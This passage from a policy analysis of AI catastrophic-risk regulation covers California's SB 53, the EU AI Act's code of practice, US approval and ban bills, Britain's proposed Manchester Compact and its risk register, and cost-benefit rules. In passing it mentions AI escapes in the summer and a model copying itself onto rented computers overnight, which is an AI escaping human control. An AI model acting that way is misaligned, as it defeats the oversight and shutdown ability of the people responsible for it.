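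The letter should matter most to a listener who hoped the companies had a private solution. Suppose this listener saw a 30% chance that a solution existed, and put the risk of catastrophe at 1% with one and 10% without. Their overall estimate of the risk would be 7.3%. If the letter convinced them that no solution exists, their estimate would rise to 10%.

The institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model, so its findings protect people only if ministers or companies act on them. A body created to look for dangers may also have an interest in finding some. Publishing its methods would help address this concern, because other researchers could repeat the tests.

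### Disclosure in California and Europe

In their June 2025 report, Newsom's experts recommended transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. They drew lessons from tobacco and oil companies, which knew their products were harmful long before the public did. They also thought the evidence for some severe dangers had grown since their draft in March.

Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow those procedures. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

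New York and Illinois have since passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California is still working out how to apply its own. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of Ziosi's co-authors, also helped lead the 2025 expert report, so he is partly assessing his own advice.

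The law lets outsiders check whether a company follows its safety plan, but the company writes the plan and can easily comply with a vague one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise money in September. The threat of public embarrassment may therefore deter companies more than the fine does. Industry critics instead object that each state's rules add paperwork and that a national market needs a single set of rules.

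The European Union's AI Act, which carries larger penalties, has since August 2025 required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. The risks it lists include loss of human control over AI, help with weapons or cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

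A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies that follow the code decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and must justify the decision. SB 53 has the same weakness of leaving this decision to companies, though in the EU a regulator can question their justification.

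If a developer doesn't understand why its model behaves well in tests, disclosure can't give the public an explanation. The developer can only report honestly that it doesn't know.

### Bills to require approval

Members of Congress have proposed going further. Senator Adam Schiff explains his reasons in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), written five days after Coxon resigned. He calls himself "far from an expert" and says people in the industry have for years told him about an existential threat. He also argues that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and that this failed. That is a fair reason not to rely on AI companies' promises, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

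Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later, stronger bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. As of early December, none of the three is law.

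| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| **SAFE AI Act** (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and possibly limits on how fast abilities grow |

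The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues think it is the strongest, but they criticise its timetable because most of it, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would start in July 2028. Amodei warned in September of a botnet within six to twelve months.

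An approval system puts the burden of proof on the developer, and its effect depends on how much proof the regulator requires. If developers had to show that a more capable model would reliably do as intended, the British institute's letter implies that none could do so at present, and the law would be a ban until somebody made a scientific breakthrough. If developers only had to pass existing tests, the regulator might approve a dangerous model because the tests missed the problem. Legislators who vote for an approval system without deciding how much proof to require are leaving the most important decision to the regulator.

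Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not passed. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. That is a serious problem if the list of traits is too broad, and a narrower definition would help. Casar has since called for making a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority. Such a ban would leave existing products alone, but inspectors would need to know how companies do their research.

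A ban on superintelligence needs the least evidence of danger to start, but it may make some of the evidence for lifting it harder to get. Researchers could still study the alignment of weaker systems, but critics could always say that a stronger one might behave differently. People who think the danger is severe will accept this difficulty, while anyone who expects AI to cure diseases will want the law to state what would end the ban.

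### The Manchester Compact

A national law can't bind a foreign rival, and fear of China was Trump's reason for carrying on. On November 30, 2026, Burnham called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

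Burnham had the institute's letter and a recent incident to support him. He told the committee that hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, apparently with help from AI (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Like the escapes in the summer, the attack is evidence only about present-day AI.

The compact is still only a proposal, and Britain has no general law on advanced AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before such a law. Waiting for those principles is reasonable in the case of a slowdown, which achieves little if rivals carry on. It is harder to justify for incident reports or inspections of companies in Britain, which would be useful whatever China did.

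Almost any government could sign a promise to keep humans in control, because none says it wants the opposite. Checking compliance is harder, because officials in one country would need to know whether a laboratory in another was letting AI design its successors, and a company's own statement wouldn't be enough. If the G20 agrees on the principle but not on inspection, supporters of a slowdown will gain little, and opponents can still say that China might cheat.

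### Britain's risk register

Most government disaster planning follows routine procedures that officials wrote for dangers other than AI. Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment that ranks emergencies by likelihood and impact. Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are less likely than 1 in 100,000 per year or more than two years away.

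The likelihood floor wouldn't exclude AI. Spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% by 2100 is about 1 in 64,000 per year, which is above the floor. Hubinger's 10% in a decade is roughly 1% per year, a thousand times the floor. The obstacle is the two-year time limit, which now runs to December 2028. It excludes a catastrophe expected at the end of the decade, but not the botnet Amodei described.

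The register also classifies AI as a chronic risk, one that slowly makes other problems worse, rather than a sudden emergency. That fits fraud and lost jobs, but not a model that copies itself onto rented computers overnight, when somebody must know which agency is in charge and whether it can order a shutdown. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control emergencies needed 12 of the 13 government abilities they rated, so a single gap could make the response fail. They expected existing institutions to cope better with biological attacks and cyberattacks.

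A short horizon keeps officials from spending time on speculation, and most distant dangers will look different by the time they are near. But preparations can take longer than two years, so a danger added to the register only when it is two years away may arrive before the government is ready.

### American cost-benefit rules

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) found that no public assessment had tried to estimate the value of regulating misaligned AI. He proposed amending the circular to tell agencies to estimate the probabilities and losses of a catastrophe as well as they can, and to give a convincing argument in words whenever the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. He also proposed an executive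 order requiring agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work.

Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for this purpose. Suppose a heart drug would save 5,000 lives but has a 0.001% chance of an undetected fault that would kill 10 million people. Approving the drug is clearly better, because the expected number of deaths is 100, but a rule based only on the worst case would forbid it. In a pandemic, such a rule is no help in choosing a policy, because no policy completely removes the worst case.

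He also thinks that officials can't avoid probabilities, since whatever they choose amounts to a bet. This goes too far, because many people who bet on draws from Ellsberg's urn make choices that no single probability explains, and they aren't obviously confused. Still, when an official writes down a probability, other people can challenge it.

His amendment would also make agencies consider "fat tails", where extreme outcomes are much more common than a bell curve suggests. In his climate example, there is a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than five degrees. With a bell curve, nearly all of that 5% lies below six degrees. With a fat tail, the chance of warming above ten degrees could be more than 1%. Suppose warming of five to six degrees causes a loss of 10, and warming above ten degrees a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from that 5%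 is 0.5 with the bell curve. If 1% lies above ten degrees and the other 4% between five and six, it is 10.4, about twenty times as much. An agency that considered only the most likely kinds of AI accident could underestimate the danger in the same way.

Discounting, which gives future benefits less weight, matters less for AI than for climate. At 7% a year, one of the standard rates in the 2003 version of the circular, a benefit 50 years away counts for about 3% of its value, but one ten years away counts for about half. If the September warnings are right about timing, an agency's estimate will depend far more on the probability it chooses than on the discount rate.

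The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023 and lowered the standard rate to 2%. In January 2025 Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 version, which predates the proposed amendment by almost two decades. Even an amended circular would apply only to regulations. The White House accord is a voluntary agreement, so no agency had to estimate how much it would reduce the risk.
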